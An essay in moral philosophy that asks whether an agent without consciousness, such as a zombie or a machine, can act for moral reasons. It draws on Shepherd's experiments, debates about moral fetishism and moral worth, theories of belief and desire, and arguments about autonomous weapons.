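A capacity can matter even when it is not being used. A parrot and a French speaker can both say "bonjour", but only the speaker is greeting anyone, because the rest of her French, though unused, lets her understand the word. A defender has to say what the capacity for feeling similarly contributes to the rescue. Perhaps the passer-by could not believe that children ought to be protected, or care about them, if she had never felt anything. That may be true, but it repeats one of the earlier claims about attitudes or feeling,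 which the charge about nonconscious actions does not answer.

### What do people think of a machine that returns a wallet?

Ordinary opinion seems to favour the defender. In *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility*, Shepherd (2014) reports three experiments with paid participants recruited online through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The most relevant one compares agents that behave identically and differ only in whether they are conscious.

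In that experiment, 179 adults read about a future in which humans build machines that "look, talk, and act just like humans". Some participants read that the machines actually feel pain, experience emotions, see colours and consciously deliberate. The others read that the machines do none of these things, and feel no pain even when they say "Ouch!" In the story, a machine called Sal notices that a man has left his wallet on a table in a coffee shop. In one version Sal returns it, and in another he steals it.

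Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "When Sal returned the wallet, he acted of his own free will" on a scale from 1 to 6. Shepherd treats high scores as agreement, although the description of this scale reverses the labels. The average was 4.98 for the conscious Sal and 2.97 for the nonconscious one, and whether he returned or stole the wallet made no significant difference. Participants gave similar ratings for whether Sal was morally responsible, was in control, deserved praise or blame, and had decided to do what he did.

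Of the participants who read about the nonconscious Sal, 73% thought it made sense to suppose that he behaved just like a human being without being conscious. Of those who read about the conscious Sal, 92% thought his description made sense. So most people could conceive of the nonconscious machine, and their low ratings for free will probably don't just reflect confusion about the story.

The other two experiments are about a conscious man called Jim, so they bear on the passer-by rather than the zombie. In one, 166 adults read that Jim's brain processes the right side of his visual field without his being aware of anything there. When a man crept up on that side and Jim punched him, people tended to agree, though not strongly, that Jim did so of his own free will. The average ratings were 4.17 when the story described Jim as violent and 4.21 when it described him as peaceable. When Jim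 consciously saw the man, they were 5.64 and 5.06 respectively. But 40 of the 99 people who read the nonconscious versions thought Jim was aware of punching the man. The other 59 gave an average rating of 3.85, only just above the midpoint.

In the other experiment, which had 144 participants, Jim threw the punch with a hand he could not consciously control, and the averages fell to 2.91 and 2.14. People therefore don't clearly agree that what we do nonconsciously can still be a full exercise of moral agency, which is the assumption behind Semler's charge.

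None of this tells us directly about acting for reasons, because nobody asked the participants whether Sal had acted for one. Free will is a different matter, since someone who thinks nobody has free will can still agree that people sometimes return wallets because it is right. The statement that Sal decided to return the wallet is closer to saying that he acted for a reason, but people often act for reasons out of habit, without deciding anything.

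The story also doesn't mention any belief that returning the wallet is right, or any desire to do what is right, which are what matter most in the stranger case. Some participants may have assumed that a nonconscious machine has neither. The story also removes conscious deliberation along with feeling. Shepherd acknowledges that it is unclear whether people distinguish experience from access, so the low ratings could reflect the loss of either.

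Shepherd thinks popular opinion, though not decisive, puts a burden on philosophers to either explain how consciousness is connected with free will and responsibility or justify giving up the idea that it is. Semler describes almost the reverse burden. Hatcher, who cites Shepherd's work and defends his own consciousness requirement, agrees that such intuitions are not enough without an argument. A closer test of the stranger case would be to tell people that Sal believes returning the wallet is right and wants to do what is right, and then ask them why he returned it.

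## Is wanting to do what is right a good enough moral motive?

Suppose a conscious woman, with all the usual feelings, helps a stranger because she believes that helping is right and wants to do what is right. Semler's nonconscious agent has the same belief and desire. Many people would admire the woman's motive, but some philosophers think it is flawed, and a few would give her no credit for helping. If these philosophers are right, the nonconscious agent's motive is flawed too, but not because the agent lacks experience. So before asking what experience could add, we need to know whether this belief and desire are a good enough motive for anyone.

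### Two ways of wanting what is right

"She wants to do what is right" can mean two things. Lillehammer (1997), in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, explains the ambiguity with Quine's example "I want a sloop". On what philosophers call the *de dicto* reading, the speaker wants to have a sloop, a kind of sailing boat, without having a particular one in mind, and the idea of a sloop is part of what she wants. On the *de re* reading, she wants a particular boat, which is in fact a sloop, and she could want it without knowing what a sloop is.

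An agent with a de dicto desire to do what is right wants to do the right thing, whatever it turns out to be. An agent with a de re desire wants something that is in fact right, such as getting the stranger out of the road, but need not think of it as right. Semler's agent has the de dicto desire, so it needs the concept of rightness.

A de re desire isn't always a good motive. Howard (2021), in *Moral Fetishism and a Third Desire for What's Right*, points out that Kant's prudent shopkeeper wants to treat his customers honestly. Treating them honestly is right, so he has a de re desire to do what is right, but only because honesty is good for business. Philosophers who favour de re motives therefore usually add that the agent must want the thing for its own sake.

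Howard thinks that both sides have overlooked a third reading of "wanting to do what is right". Suppose Jules tries a burger with pineapple and hibiscus sauce and from then on craves any burger that has them. Those ingredients make a burger a "Big Kahuna burger", but Jules doesn't connect that name with his craving. He wants a Big Kahuna burger, though no particular one, and he doesn't think of it by that name. An agent could likewise want to do acts of the right kind, because of the features that make them right, without thinking of them as right. For example, it might want to help people whenever the considerations in favour of helping outweigh those against, and never ask what morality requires.

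Johnson King (2018), in *Trying to Act Rightly*, adds that "de dicto" and "de re" apply to our descriptions of desires, not to the desires themselves. If fairness is one of the things that make acts right, a desire to act fairly can be described both as a desire to do what is right, de re, and as a desire to do what is fair, de dicto. In the stranger case, it is usually clearer just to say what the agent wants, whether that is to do what is right or for the stranger to be safe.

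### Smith's fetishism objection

The best-known objection to wanting to do what is right comes from Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994). Smith was arguing against externalists, who hold that judging an act right doesn't by itself motivate a person to do it, or even make it irrational to lack that motivation. He thought they couldn't explain why the motivations of good, strong-willed people reliably change when they change their minds about what is right.

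Lillehammer sets out the argument with a voter who has always supported the libertarians. A friend persuades her that she ought to vote for the social democrats, and she becomes motivated to do so. Her old desire to vote libertarian can't explain the change. An externalist can say that she wanted all along to do whatever is right, and now has a new belief about what that is. But Smith thinks this gives good people the wrong motive. In a passage quoted in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds* (Tal and Tierney 2023), he says that a good person cares about being honest, about how family and friends are faring, and about much else, all for its own sake. He calls it "a fetish or moral vice" to care in this way only about doing what one believes to be right.

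Smith's example is a man who can save either his wife or a stranger, and who wants to save his wife only because he believes it is right. Smith connects this with Bernard Williams's remark that a husband who consults morality at such a moment has "one thought too many". We could say something similar about an agent whose only basic desire is to do what is right. It pulls the stranger out of the road only as a means of doing right, and if someone convinced it that leaving the stranger there was right, it would have no reason left to help.

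Lillehammer objects that the husband hasn't changed his mind about anything, so his case can't show what should motivate people who have. He also describes people in whom the desire to do what is right looks like a strength. A woman who is temporarily tired of her husband meets someone charming at a party. She judges that an affair would be wrong because of her husband's feelings, but at the moment she is indifferent to them. Her standing desire to do what is right keeps her from having the affair. A father discovers that his son is a murderer and goes to the police because he thinks it is right, knowing that his son will be executed as a result. It would be odd to demand that a good father want his son's death for its own sake.

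Bosco (2025) similarly argues that a desire to do what is right sometimes enables people to act rightly when other considerations pull them away. I don't think anyone would call the woman at the party a fetishist. But presumably she usually cares about her husband, and her desire to do right takes over when her affection fails. Smith's fetishist has no such affection, since all his other moral desires derive from his desire to do right.

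Semler says that her agent wants to do what is right, but she doesn't say that it wants nothing else for its own sake, and she later allows it to want other people to be well off. The fetishism objection therefore applies only if the agent wants nothing else for its own sake. Even then, the agent is less disturbing than the husband, because a wife can reasonably expect her husband to save her out of love, while a stranger can't expect this from a passer-by.

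Howard sides with Smith and adds an argument that draws on earlier work by Philippa Foot, Jonathan Dancy and Philip Stratton-Lake. To be tall is to have enough height, but tallness itself has no height. Similarly, goodness may be a measure of value that has no value of its own, and rightness may just be a measure of how strongly moral reasons support an act. If so, someone who wants rightness apart from the features that make acts right is motivated by a measure of moral reasons instead of by the reasons themselves.

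Johnson King replies that features such as fairness also depend on further features. An act may be right because it is fair, fair because it distributes benefits on reasonable grounds, and its grounds may be reasonable because they give most to those in greatest need. She sees nothing special about the level just below rightness in this chain. Anyone who thinks that wanting to do right is a fetish, but wanting to be fair is not, needs to explain the difference.

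She also thinks that philosophers have compared the wrong cases. They tend to contrast someone who wants to do right but has false moral beliefs with someone who wants to be fair and knows what fairness requires. The first agent behaves worse, but the false beliefs may be the reason. If both agents have true beliefs, or both have false ones, she thinks neither motive is much better than the other. This is a good reply to complaints about misguided do-gooders, but it doesn't explain away our reaction to the husband, because he is right that he should save his wife.

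### Is rightness a reason at all?

Another, more direct objection to Semler's argument comes from buck-passers, philosophers who hold that an act's rightness is not a reason to do it. They think the reasons are the features that make the act right, such as the stranger's being in danger, and that adding rightness as a further reason would count the same thing twice. If so, an agent that helps because helping is right is acting on something that isn't a reason, so it can't be acting for a moral reason.

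Johnson King answers that one reason can depend on another without being redundant. For example, the fact that a salad contains vegetables is a reason to eat it, and so is the fact that it is healthy, even though it is healthy partly because it contains vegetables. We might still hesitate to add the two reasons together, as if they made the case for eating the salad twice as strong. But an agent can act on either one, which is all the stranger case requires.

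Anyone still unconvinced can change the example. Suppose the agent instead wants the stranger to be safe and believes that pulling her out of the road will make her safe. It then acts because she is in danger, which a buck-passer accepts as a moral reason. Someone who denies that nonconscious agents can act for moral reasons therefore has to answer both versions.

### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck accepts his society's morality and believes that helping a slave escape is wrong. When he has a good opportunity to turn Jim in, he decides to keep helping him, although he thinks he may go to hell for it. Robison, in *Moral Worth and Consciousness*, adds that Huck cannot clearly explain, even to himself, why he does this. Jonathan Bennett brought the case to philosophers' attention in 1974, and Nomy Arpaly later made it central to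 the debate about moral worth.

Arpaly thinks Huck deserves praise. On her reading, his time with Jim keeps giving him evidence that Jim is a person just like him, and he responds to that evidence without deliberating. (Whether he must be conscious of his reason is a further question.) Many readers share her view of Huck, and it is hard to think he would have been a better boy if he had obeyed his conscience.

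Huck is almost the reverse of Semler's agent. He does the right thing while believing it is wrong, so a desire to do what is right can't be what moves him. That desire alone would have led him to turn Jim in. If Huck still acts for a moral reason, then an agent can do so without believing that its act is right. It doesn't follow that an agent that does act on that belief fails to act for a moral reason, since there may be more than one way to do so.

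### What gives a right act moral worth?

An act has moral worth if the agent deserves credit for doing the right thing, and nearly everyone agrees that this rules out doing it by accident. Tal and Tierney imagine a professor who gives her students generous extensions during a pandemic because she wants good evaluations. Giving extensions is right, but her motive could just as easily have led her to inflate their grades.

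Philosophers disagree about which motives prevent a right act from being an accident. The main accounts are these:

- **Arpaly:** The agent must do the right thing in response to the features that make it right. The stronger the moral concern behind the act, the more praise the agent deserves.
- **Markovits:** The agent's reasons for acting must coincide with the reasons that morally justify the act. Moral worth comes in degrees, depending on how far they coincide.
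- **Sliwa:** Concern for doing what is right must motivate the agent, together with knowledge that this is the right thing to do.
- **Johnson King:** The agent must be trying to do the right thing and succeed. A belief that the act is right can be enough, even if it isn't knowledge.

Now suppose the professor gives extensions because she cares about her students' well-being, but thinks she is acting wrongly because extensions break a university rule. Arpaly and Markovits would give her credit, as they do Huck. Sliwa and Johnson King would deny that her act has moral worth. They could point out that concern for people's well-being often leads to wrong acts too, as in Barbara Herman's example of someone who kindly helps an art thief with a heavy painting. Johnson King thinks such concern reflects well on the agent's character, but that the agent gets no credit for having done right.

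The art thief example shows that caring about people doesn't guarantee acting rightly, but neither does wanting to do right, since people have false beliefs about what is right. Coates (2021), in *Moral Worth and Accidentally Right Actions*, appeals to conditional reasons to defend the view that responding to right-making reasons is enough. Perhaps someone's need is a reason to help only if the help isn't for a theft. An agent sensitive to that condition would leave the painting alone, and its helping in other cases would look much less like luck. In *One Desire Too Many*, Howard also argues that the appeal to luck doesn't show that a virtuous person needs a desire for rightness as such.

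Even those who think the agent needs a moral belief disagree about whether that belief must amount to knowledge. Sinhababu (2024), in *Moral Worth in Gettier Cases*, imagines two people who text a wise rabbi with moral questions. One gets an answer from the rabbi, and the other gets the same answer from a thief who has stolen the rabbi's phone and happens to be right. Only the first person gains moral knowledge, but Sinhababu thinks acting on the answers gives both the same moral worth. Huang (2025), in *Is Moral Knowledge Necessary for Moral Worth?*, doesn't find the example convincing. The dispute would matter for an agent that got all its moral beliefs from what others told it, whether or not it was conscious.

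Several philosophers now think that we don't have to choose between concern for people and concern for rightness. Tal and Tierney start from wrongdoing. One man might torment a neighbour because he enjoys the neighbour's suffering, while another does it because he wants to do something wrong. It seems that either motive can make the act worse. They argue that blame for wrong acts and credit for right ones are alike in the relevant ways, so both concern for people and concern for rightness can add to an act's moral worth. Johnson King has also come to give caring a larger place. In a 2025 interview about her book *Praiseworthiness* for the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight*, she says that our praiseworthiness depends on what we care about and how we try to act on it.

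### Three helpers that feel nothing

Suppose three nonconscious agents each pull a stranger out of the path of a car. The dutiful helper wants to do what is right and wants nothing else for its own sake. The protective helper wants the stranger to be safe and has no view about whether saving her is right. The approval-seeking helper wants bystanders to think well of it. Assume for now that nonconscious agents can have such desires, and that each helper acts on its desire in the ordinary way.

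| Helper | What moves it | Does it act for a moral reason? | Moral worth for Arpaly and Markovits | Moral worth for Sliwa and Johnson King |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutiful | Helping is right | Yes, unless rightness is not a reason | No | Yes, but for Sliwa only if it knows that helping is right |
| Protective | The stranger is in danger | Yes | Yes | No |
| Approval-seeking | Bystanders will be impressed | No | No | No |

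The results would be the same for three humans with the same motives, because the accounts, as stated, depend on what moved the agent and what it believed or knew. An opponent could argue that the protective helper's concern isn't real concern unless the helper feels it, but that would be an objection to our description of the helper.

The approval-seeking helper does what the others do, but not for a moral reason. It would leave the stranger in the road if the bystanders were people who laugh at rescuers, while the dutiful and protective helpers would still pull her out.

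The accounts imply opposite conclusions about these two, so neither is a safe example of moral worth. An agent with both motives is a better example. Suppose it wants the stranger to be safe, knows that saving her is right, wants to do what is right, and is moved partly by each desire. It then seems to satisfy all four accounts. On Robison's theory, a right act has moral worth to the extent that the agent's own values explain why it reliably does what is right. An agent with both motives could do well on this theory too, as long as its values shaped what it noticed and how it responded.

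An agent can also act for a moral reason without its act having moral worth. Suppose the protective helper spends an hour comforting a stranger with a sprained ankle, and so fails to call an ambulance for three badly injured people. The stranger's pain moves the helper, and it counts morally in favour of comforting her. But staying with her was wrong in the circumstances, so the helper can't get credit for acting rightly.

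### When the belief is false

So far the dutiful helper's beliefs about what is right have been true. Now suppose it sees a man struggling with a heavy painting, believes that it is right to help him, and carries the painting to his van. The man is an art thief, so the helper's belief is false. On all of these accounts, only right acts have moral worth, so the helper's act has none.

The dutiful helper's motive still seems better than a wish for approval. People who act on false beliefs can act for an apparent reason, as when someone answers the phone because they think a friend is calling, but the caller is an insurance salesman. In the same way, the helper acts for an apparent moral reason. Johnson King recommends judging such agents' motives, beliefs and acts separately, and giving them partial credit for what they get right. The helper can then get credit for trying to do right, even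 though it failed.

The protective helper would probably have carried the painting too. Johnson King notes that such mistakes can undermine any motive. Someone who wants to be fair may be wrong about what fairness requires, and someone who wants to eat a tomato may bite into a persimmon by mistake.

In the case of the thief, the helper was mistaken about the facts, but it could also be mistaken about morality. If the dutiful helper had Huck's beliefs, it would hand Jim over because it thought this was right. Handing Jim over is much worse than carrying a painting, and nothing morally favours doing it. The helper's reason would be moral only in the sense that the helper thinks of it as moral.

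So it matters exactly what the dutiful helper wants. Lillehammer distinguishes a desire to do what is right from a desire to do what one *believes* is right. A helper that wants only to act on its moral beliefs gets what it wants when it hands Jim over, whereas one that wants to do what is really right does not, although it may never find out. Wanting to do what is really right also gives the helper a reason to check its beliefs. As Johnson King describes it, trying to act rightly includes thinking about what morality requires, with the aim of doing it, and an agent that did this might eventually doubt its society's views on slavery.

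Semler's claim that her agent acts for a moral reason is therefore safest if we assume that the agent's belief is true. The need for this assumption is unrelated to consciousness, since many conscious people in Huck's society made the same mistake about slavery.

### If we would not praise it, did it have a moral reason?

Many people would find it odd to praise the dutiful helper and may conclude that the helper didn't act for a moral reason. This inference confuses three claims: that the agent acted for a moral reason, that its act has moral worth, and that we can hold it accountable. Holding an agent accountable means treating it as someone we can properly thank, resent, or ask to make amends.

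We often have good reasons not to praise people who acted for moral reasons. Johnson King discusses the applause for essential workers early in the COVID-19 pandemic, which some of the workers publicly criticised. She thinks such praise can be insincere, distracting and manipulative. These faults in the praise don't show that the workers acted for the wrong reasons. Similarly, an eight-year-old might hand in a wallet because keeping it would be wrong. We wouldn't hold her as accountable as an adult if she had kept it, but she could still have handed it in for a moral reason.

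A defender of the consciousness requirement can answer that nurses and eight-year-olds have feelings, whereas the dutiful helper has none and so could never deserve praise. Madva argues for this on behalf of Strawson. *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) replied to people who feared that determinism would make moral responsibility senseless. Strawson thought we should start from how we treat one another, so he gave resentment and gratitude a central place. To Madva, it seems absurd to praise someone wholeheartedly while knowing for certain that they can't feel anything in response. He also doubds that a zombie could have the standing to blame us, since a zombie that shouts "I'll never forgive you" feels no rage.

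Most of this concerns what happens after an act. If real praise requires someone who can feel it, we can't really praise the dutiful helper, but that doesn't change why it pulled the stranger out of the road. Madva's claim that zombies have no "qualitatively good or ill wills" does bear on motive. On a Strawsonian view, we resent people for their ill will towards us and are grateful to them for their good will. If good will has to be felt, the protective helper has none, and perhaps it doesn't help for the stranger's sake. But this argument depends on what good will is, and our reluctance to praise the helper can't settle that.

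One can also accept Strawson's starting point without drawing Madva's conclusion. Podschwadek (2017), in *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?*, suggests that we feel resentment and gratitude towards agents because we think they can evaluate their reasons by moral rules and change them. He stays neutral on whether this requires experience. He thinks a praiseworthy agent must be able to reject moral rules and must follow them because it endorses them, so a machine that could only follow its rules would deserve no praise. A conscious being that could only follow its rules would fail this test too. The dutiful helper could pass it if it had considered leaving the stranger to save itself, could have done so, and helped because it thought it should.

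David Shoemaker separates responsibility into three kinds: attributability, answerability and accountability. An agent may express its character in an act, or be able to give its reasons for the act, without being a suitable target for anger. Semler counts Shoemaker and Strawson among the philosophers whose theories make emotion central to responsibility, and she accepts that her argument won't convince people who hold such theories.

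Semler's own reply to the worry about praise is that some of our practices may lose their point even if the agent still deserves credit. If we praise people to make them happy, there is no point in praising the dutiful helper. But the helper took a moral consideration as its reason and acted on it, and she thinks this is enough to make it praiseworthy. She says something similar about blame. Suppose a zombie has harmed someone, knows that this was wrong, can explain why, and offers to compensate the victim. Semler doesn't see why its inability to feel what the victim feels should stop us from holding it responsible.

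The reply works better for credit than for accountability. Johnson King says that praise can please people but also lets us affirm our moral commitments, and we could do that by praising an agent that feels nothing. But besides compensation and a correct explanation, the zombie's victim may want it to feel guilty, which it can't. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, also from 2025, Semler herself argues that we should sometimes prefer a conscious decision-maker to a nonconscious one, even if both are genuine moral agents, because some relationships and some forms of responsibility require more than moral agency. So someone could accept that the zombie can't be fully accountable and still think that it offered to compensate her because it owed her that.

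## Can a being that feels nothing hold moral beliefs and desires at all?

The dutiful helper pulls a stranger out of the path of a car because it believes this is right and wants to do what is right. So far we have assumed that it has this belief and this desire, although it has never had an experience. Someone who thinks that acting for moral reasons requires consciousness can reject this assumption. They might doubt that such a being could believe or want anything, or only that it could have *moral* beliefs and desires.

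### What it takes to believe something

Semler considers three popular kinds of theory about belief and finds that none of them seems to require consciousness.

Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that believing something involves having an internal representation of it. The helper believes that a stranger is in the road if something inside it represents that situation and it relies on this representation as information about how things are. Dretske thought that an internal state can represent something by having the function of indicating it, as a fuel gauge has the function of indicating how much petrol is left. A fuel gauge doesn't feel anything, and the theory doesn't require a more complicated system to feel anything either.

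Interpretationists, such as Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that the helper has a belief if attributing it is part of the best way to make sense of what the helper does. If we suppose that it believes the stranger is in danger and wants her to be safe, we can predict that it will walk round a parked van to reach her, and shout if it can't get there in time. A zombie's behaviour supports the same interpretation as its human twin's.

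Functionalists identify a belief by its causes and effects. The belief that a stranger is in danger usually comes from seeing or hearing something. It leads to other beliefs, such as the belief that time is short, and combines with desires to produce action. A state could have these causes and effects whether or not it felt like anything.

Some theories of belief are harder for the helper to satisfy. Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that believing something means having a cluster of dispositions, including dispositions to have certain experiences. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge is disposed to reach for it, but also to feel surprised if the fridge turns out to be empty. The helper can't feel surprised. But Schwitzgebel doesn't make any single disposition essential, so the helper would be a borderline case at worst, because it would fit much of the pattern for belief and miss part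 of it.

### Does all thought depend on consciousness?

John Searle thought that every belief and desire represents things under some aspect, and that theories like these leave this out. A man can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H2O, because he may not know that they are the same thing. He would reach for the same glass either way, but he thinks of what he wants as water, not as H2O. Searle argued that no facts about behaviour or brain cells could fully settle which aspect a person has in mind, whereas in conscious thought there is no doubt about it.

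This creates a puzzle about unconscious beliefs. Someone fast asleep still believes that Paris is in France, but all that is happening in her head is the activity of brain cells. Searle concluded that her state counts as a belief only because it could become conscious, for instance if somebody asks her about it after she wakes up. He called this the connection principle. The helper's states can never become conscious, so on Searle's view it has no beliefs or desires.

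*Once More, Without Feeling* (Mogensen 2025) connects Searle's view with a broader one, the phenomenal intentionality hypothesis. It holds that all mental content, or what mental states are about, derives from the content of conscious states. Some who accept the hypothesis don't require that a belief itself could become conscious, as long as it is suitably related to the same subject's conscious states. The helper fails this condition too, because it has no conscious states.

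The usual objection, which Mogensen mentions, is that cognitive science constantly appeals to representations that are disconnected from consciousness. For example, the visual system works out how far away a car is by comparing the slightly different images in the two eyes, and nobody can become aware of these comparisons. Searle answered that such processes aren't really mental and only appear to be about something. Most psychologists would find that hard to accept.

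A functionalist can also dispute the example. A man who wants water under the description "H2O" will draw conclusions about hydrogen that someone who just wants water won't draw, and a zombie's thoughts could follow either pattern. Searle would say that such patterns never completely settle which description the man wants it under. He may be right, but it isn't clear that experience settles this any better. It is hard to see how the feeling of thinking that cheating is wrong could by itself make the thought about what is *wrong* instead of what is forbidden.

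If Searle is right, though, a nonconscious agent can't act for nonmoral reasons either. It can't believe that its friend is calling, so it can't pick up the phone for that reason.

### Wanting without enjoying

Defenders of the consciousness requirement seem to have a stronger case about desire. Semler adopts the functional theory, on which a state is a desire because of how it works with belief to produce action. On pleasure-based theories, wanting something involves enjoying it, or being disposed to enjoy it or the thought of getting it. If such a theory is right, a being that can't enjoy anything can't want anything.

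Semler objects that if getting what we want causes pleasure, the pleasure must be separate from the desire, because causes are separate from their effects. This works against the view that a desire is the pleasure itself, but not against the view that a desire is a disposition to feel pleasure. A desire can exist before the pleasure and still be a disposition to feel it, just as salt is soluble before it dissolves.

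She also describes a teacher, Thea, who wants a marker so that she can write on the whiteboard. Wanting the marker doesn't feel like anything to Thea. She wants it to share her knowledge, and that desire doesn't seem to feel like anything either. Semler admits that if we keep asking why Thea wants these things, we may arrive at some feeling of fulfilment, but Thea doesn't feel fulfilled while she is looking for a marker. The example shows that a desire needn't be felt at the time. But Thea, unlike the helper, can be pleased and disappointed, so someone who thinks desire requires a *capacity* for pleasure can accept everything Semler says about Thea.

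Galen Strawson challenges the functional theory with the opposite kind of case. In *Mental Reality* (1994), he imagines the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the ground. They think about the weather, hope for sunshine, and feel glad when it comes and disappointed when it doesn't. But they can't do anything, and they aren't even disposed to try, unlike a paralysed person, who would move if her body allowed it.

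If the Weather Watchers want the sun to come out, wanting something doesn't require a disposition to act. A functionalist can reply that desires have other effects besides action, such as directing attention and affecting what we notice and learn from, and that these effects help make a state a desire. This is a better reply than saying that the Weather Watchers only hope or wish for sunshine, which looks like a way of saving the theory by choosing a different word.

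The Weather Watchers are almost the reverse of zombies, since they have the feelings but not the actions. They may show that desire doesn't require a disposition to act. It doesn't follow that such a disposition is never enough for desire, or that desire requires feeling. A defender of the view that desire requires feeling must also claim that the Weather Watchers' desires and ours share a disposition to feel, and that nothing without this disposition is a desire. Someone who thinks there is more than one way to want something won't accept the second claim.

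### The man who turns on radios

Mogensen discusses another difficulty for the functional theory. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he finds switched off. He doesn't enjoy it, he doesn't want to listen to anything, and he sees no good in it. His disposition may explain why he turns on a particular radio, but it doesn't make doing so seem sensible, even to him. If a nonconscious agent's desires were all like this, we might hesitate to say that it did anything for a reason.

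Quinn thought the radio man lacks a belief that there is something good in what he is doing. Declan Smithies thinks he lacks feelings of desire. Mogensen finds it more plausible that either the belief or the feelings would be enough to make sense of what he does. On Smithies's view, no nonconscious agent's desires could ever make sense of what it does. On the other two views, the dutiful helper has an advantage over the radio man, because it believes that helping is right. It may even have an advantage over the agent with the phone, which might just be disposed to chat.

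Cases of people acting from duty support the view that a being that feels nothing could have moral desires. Mogensen reports an argument by Chris Heathwood about acts that people perform out of a sense of moral duty, with no warm feelings about them. Someone might visit a tedious uncle in hospital out of duty, for example, without looking forward to it or enjoying it. Heathwood uses such cases to argue about which desires are relevant to a person's well-being, but they also suggest that a desire to do what is right depends less on pleasure than most desires do. It would therefore be odd if a being without pleasure could have other desires but not this one.

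Smithies objects that a belief that something is good needs justification, so it can only pass on justification it gets from elsewhere. Mogensen replies that the belief could get its justification from perception, intuition or testimony, and that we could require the belief to be justified. But he is also inclined to think that a justified belief rests on a conscious state that presents something as true, so this reply makes consciousness necessary again. Someone who sees snow in the garden is justified in believing that it has snowed partly because of what it is like to see it. A blindsight patient who can only guess correctly seems to lack that justification.

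If Mogensen is right, the helper isn't justified in believing that there is a stranger in the road, however reliable its cameras are. Reliabilists, who think that beliefs are justified when they come from a reliable process, would disagree. Even if the belief is unjustified, the helper can still act on it. Someone who throws salt over her shoulder to keep away bad luck has no good grounds for believing that this works, but keeping away bad luck is still her reason for throwing it. Justification matters more on Sliwa's account of moral worth, which requires the agent to know that it is doing the right thing.

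### Does autonomy bring consciousness with it?

Even if no single belief or desire needs to be conscious, an agent that can reflect on its beliefs and desires might have to be conscious. Mogensen imagines Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot and who guides her behaviour by reflecting on what she has reason to do. Her judgements about reasons are fairly accurate and coherent, she is well informed about her options, and nobody has manipulated her into having her values. Mogensen thinks this is enough for autonomy, in the sense of governing oneself. He argues that she need not be capable of any emotion, pleasure or pain.

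This still doesn't make Artemis a zombie. She might be what the philosopher David Chalmers calls a Vulcan, a being with a rich conscious life but no feelings of pleasure, pain, happiness or sorrow. An argument that moral agents needn't have emotions would allow Vulcans to be moral agents and leave open whether zombies could be.

Mogensen thinks that some plausible theories imply that autonomous agents are conscious. According to global workspace theories, the mind consists of many specialised systems that work in parallel, and information becomes conscious when a central store makes it available to all of them. An agent without such a store might be unable to consider all its reasons when making a decision. For example, the system that noticed a stranger might not affect the system planning the route to the shops.

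According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when the mind represents that state in the right way. Autonomy seems to require a similar kind of representation, since an agent can't ask whether to act on a desire unless it can represent itself as having that desire.

Neither argument is conclusive. Mogensen points out that an autonomous agent may need a single, coherent point of view but not specialised systems that feed into it. And an agent might reflect on its desires by having *thoughts* about them, while consciousness depends on a kind of inner perception.

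If one of these theories is correct and the dutiful helper reflects on its reasons as Artemis does, then the helper is conscious, and no nonconscious agent is like it. A defender could say that this proves the consciousness requirement in a sense, but experience might still contribute nothing to the helper's acting for a reason. Similarly, every animal with kidneys may also have a heart, but the heart doesn't filter the blood. On these theories, consciousness comes with the organisation that reflection needs. Mogensen notes that we could discover this only through science, so it wouldn't follow from what we mean by acting for a reason.

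### The sociopathic soldier

In 2015, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that using autonomous weapons is wrong even if they make no more mistakes than human soldiers. In *Robot warfare*, Madock (2024) distinguishes two arguments in their work.

One objection is that machines can only follow rules, whereas nobody can reduce good moral judgement to a list of rules. Even someone who had a complete list would need judgement to apply it. Semler answers that this is a problem with how people program machines and has nothing to do with consciousness. An agent that lacks experience needn't work from a list of rules.

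The other argument is more relevant to the helper. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think that even a machine that made all the correct decisions couldn't make them for the right reasons, because it couldn't act for reasons at all. Their argument doesn't depend on Davidson's theory of action, on which acting for a reason takes a belief and a desire. They think the machine lacks both, but they also think it lacks the attitude it would need if acting for a reason instead took regarding something as a reason. T. M. Scanlon takes that attitude to be something like a belief about what counts in favour of an action, while Mark Schroeder thinks it consists in certain considerations striking the agent as salient, so that it finds itself thinking about them.

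Purves, Jenkins and Strawser show why this matters morally by describing a soldier who is a sociopath, a case Dombrovszki (2021) quotes at length in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The soldier is not a sadist, but he never sees the harm an act would do to someone as a reason against it. He joins the army, perhaps because he loves following orders, and fights on the just side in a war of self-defence. He kills many enemy soldiers, always within the rules of war, without ever recognising that their suffering is bad. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser expect us to be uneasy about sending him into battle, and think we should be just as uneasy about sending a machine.

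The soldier is not a good model for an agent with no reasons, though it is easy to share their unease about him. According to Madock's summary, he kills without any reason. But he joined up because he loves following orders, so he has beliefs and desires and acts on them. He just doesn't respond to *moral* reasons. He is also conscious, so whatever is wrong with him isn't a lack of conscious experience.

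The comparison with the soldier fits a machine that has goals but doesn't treat anyone's suffering as a reason, but not the dutiful helper, which wants to do what is right and wouldn't shoot if it believed that shooting was wrong. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser would reply that no machine could have such a desire. That may be true of the weapons they had in mind, which they describe as good at one narrow task. But the comparison doesn't show that it is true of all machines, so they would have to defend the claim with a theory of belief or desire.

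There is always some reason *why* a machine fires, just as there is a reason why a bridge collapses, but Purves, Jenkins and Strawser deny that there is any consideration *for* which it fires. Madock is therefore too quick to say, in a note, that their position is strictly speaking incorrect because machines will have reasons for their decisions, although not humanlike ones that are easy to identify.

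### Rodogno on wrongness and the colour red

None of these arguments is specifically about morality. Most of them would rule out the phone case too, as Searle's does. The argument from autonomy may not, because picking up a phone takes little reflection, but it would still apply to nonmoral decisions such as choosing a career, which can take as much reflection as any moral decision. Anyone who thinks that nonconscious agents can act for ordinary reasons but not for moral ones must therefore look for the difference in moral concepts or moral judgement.

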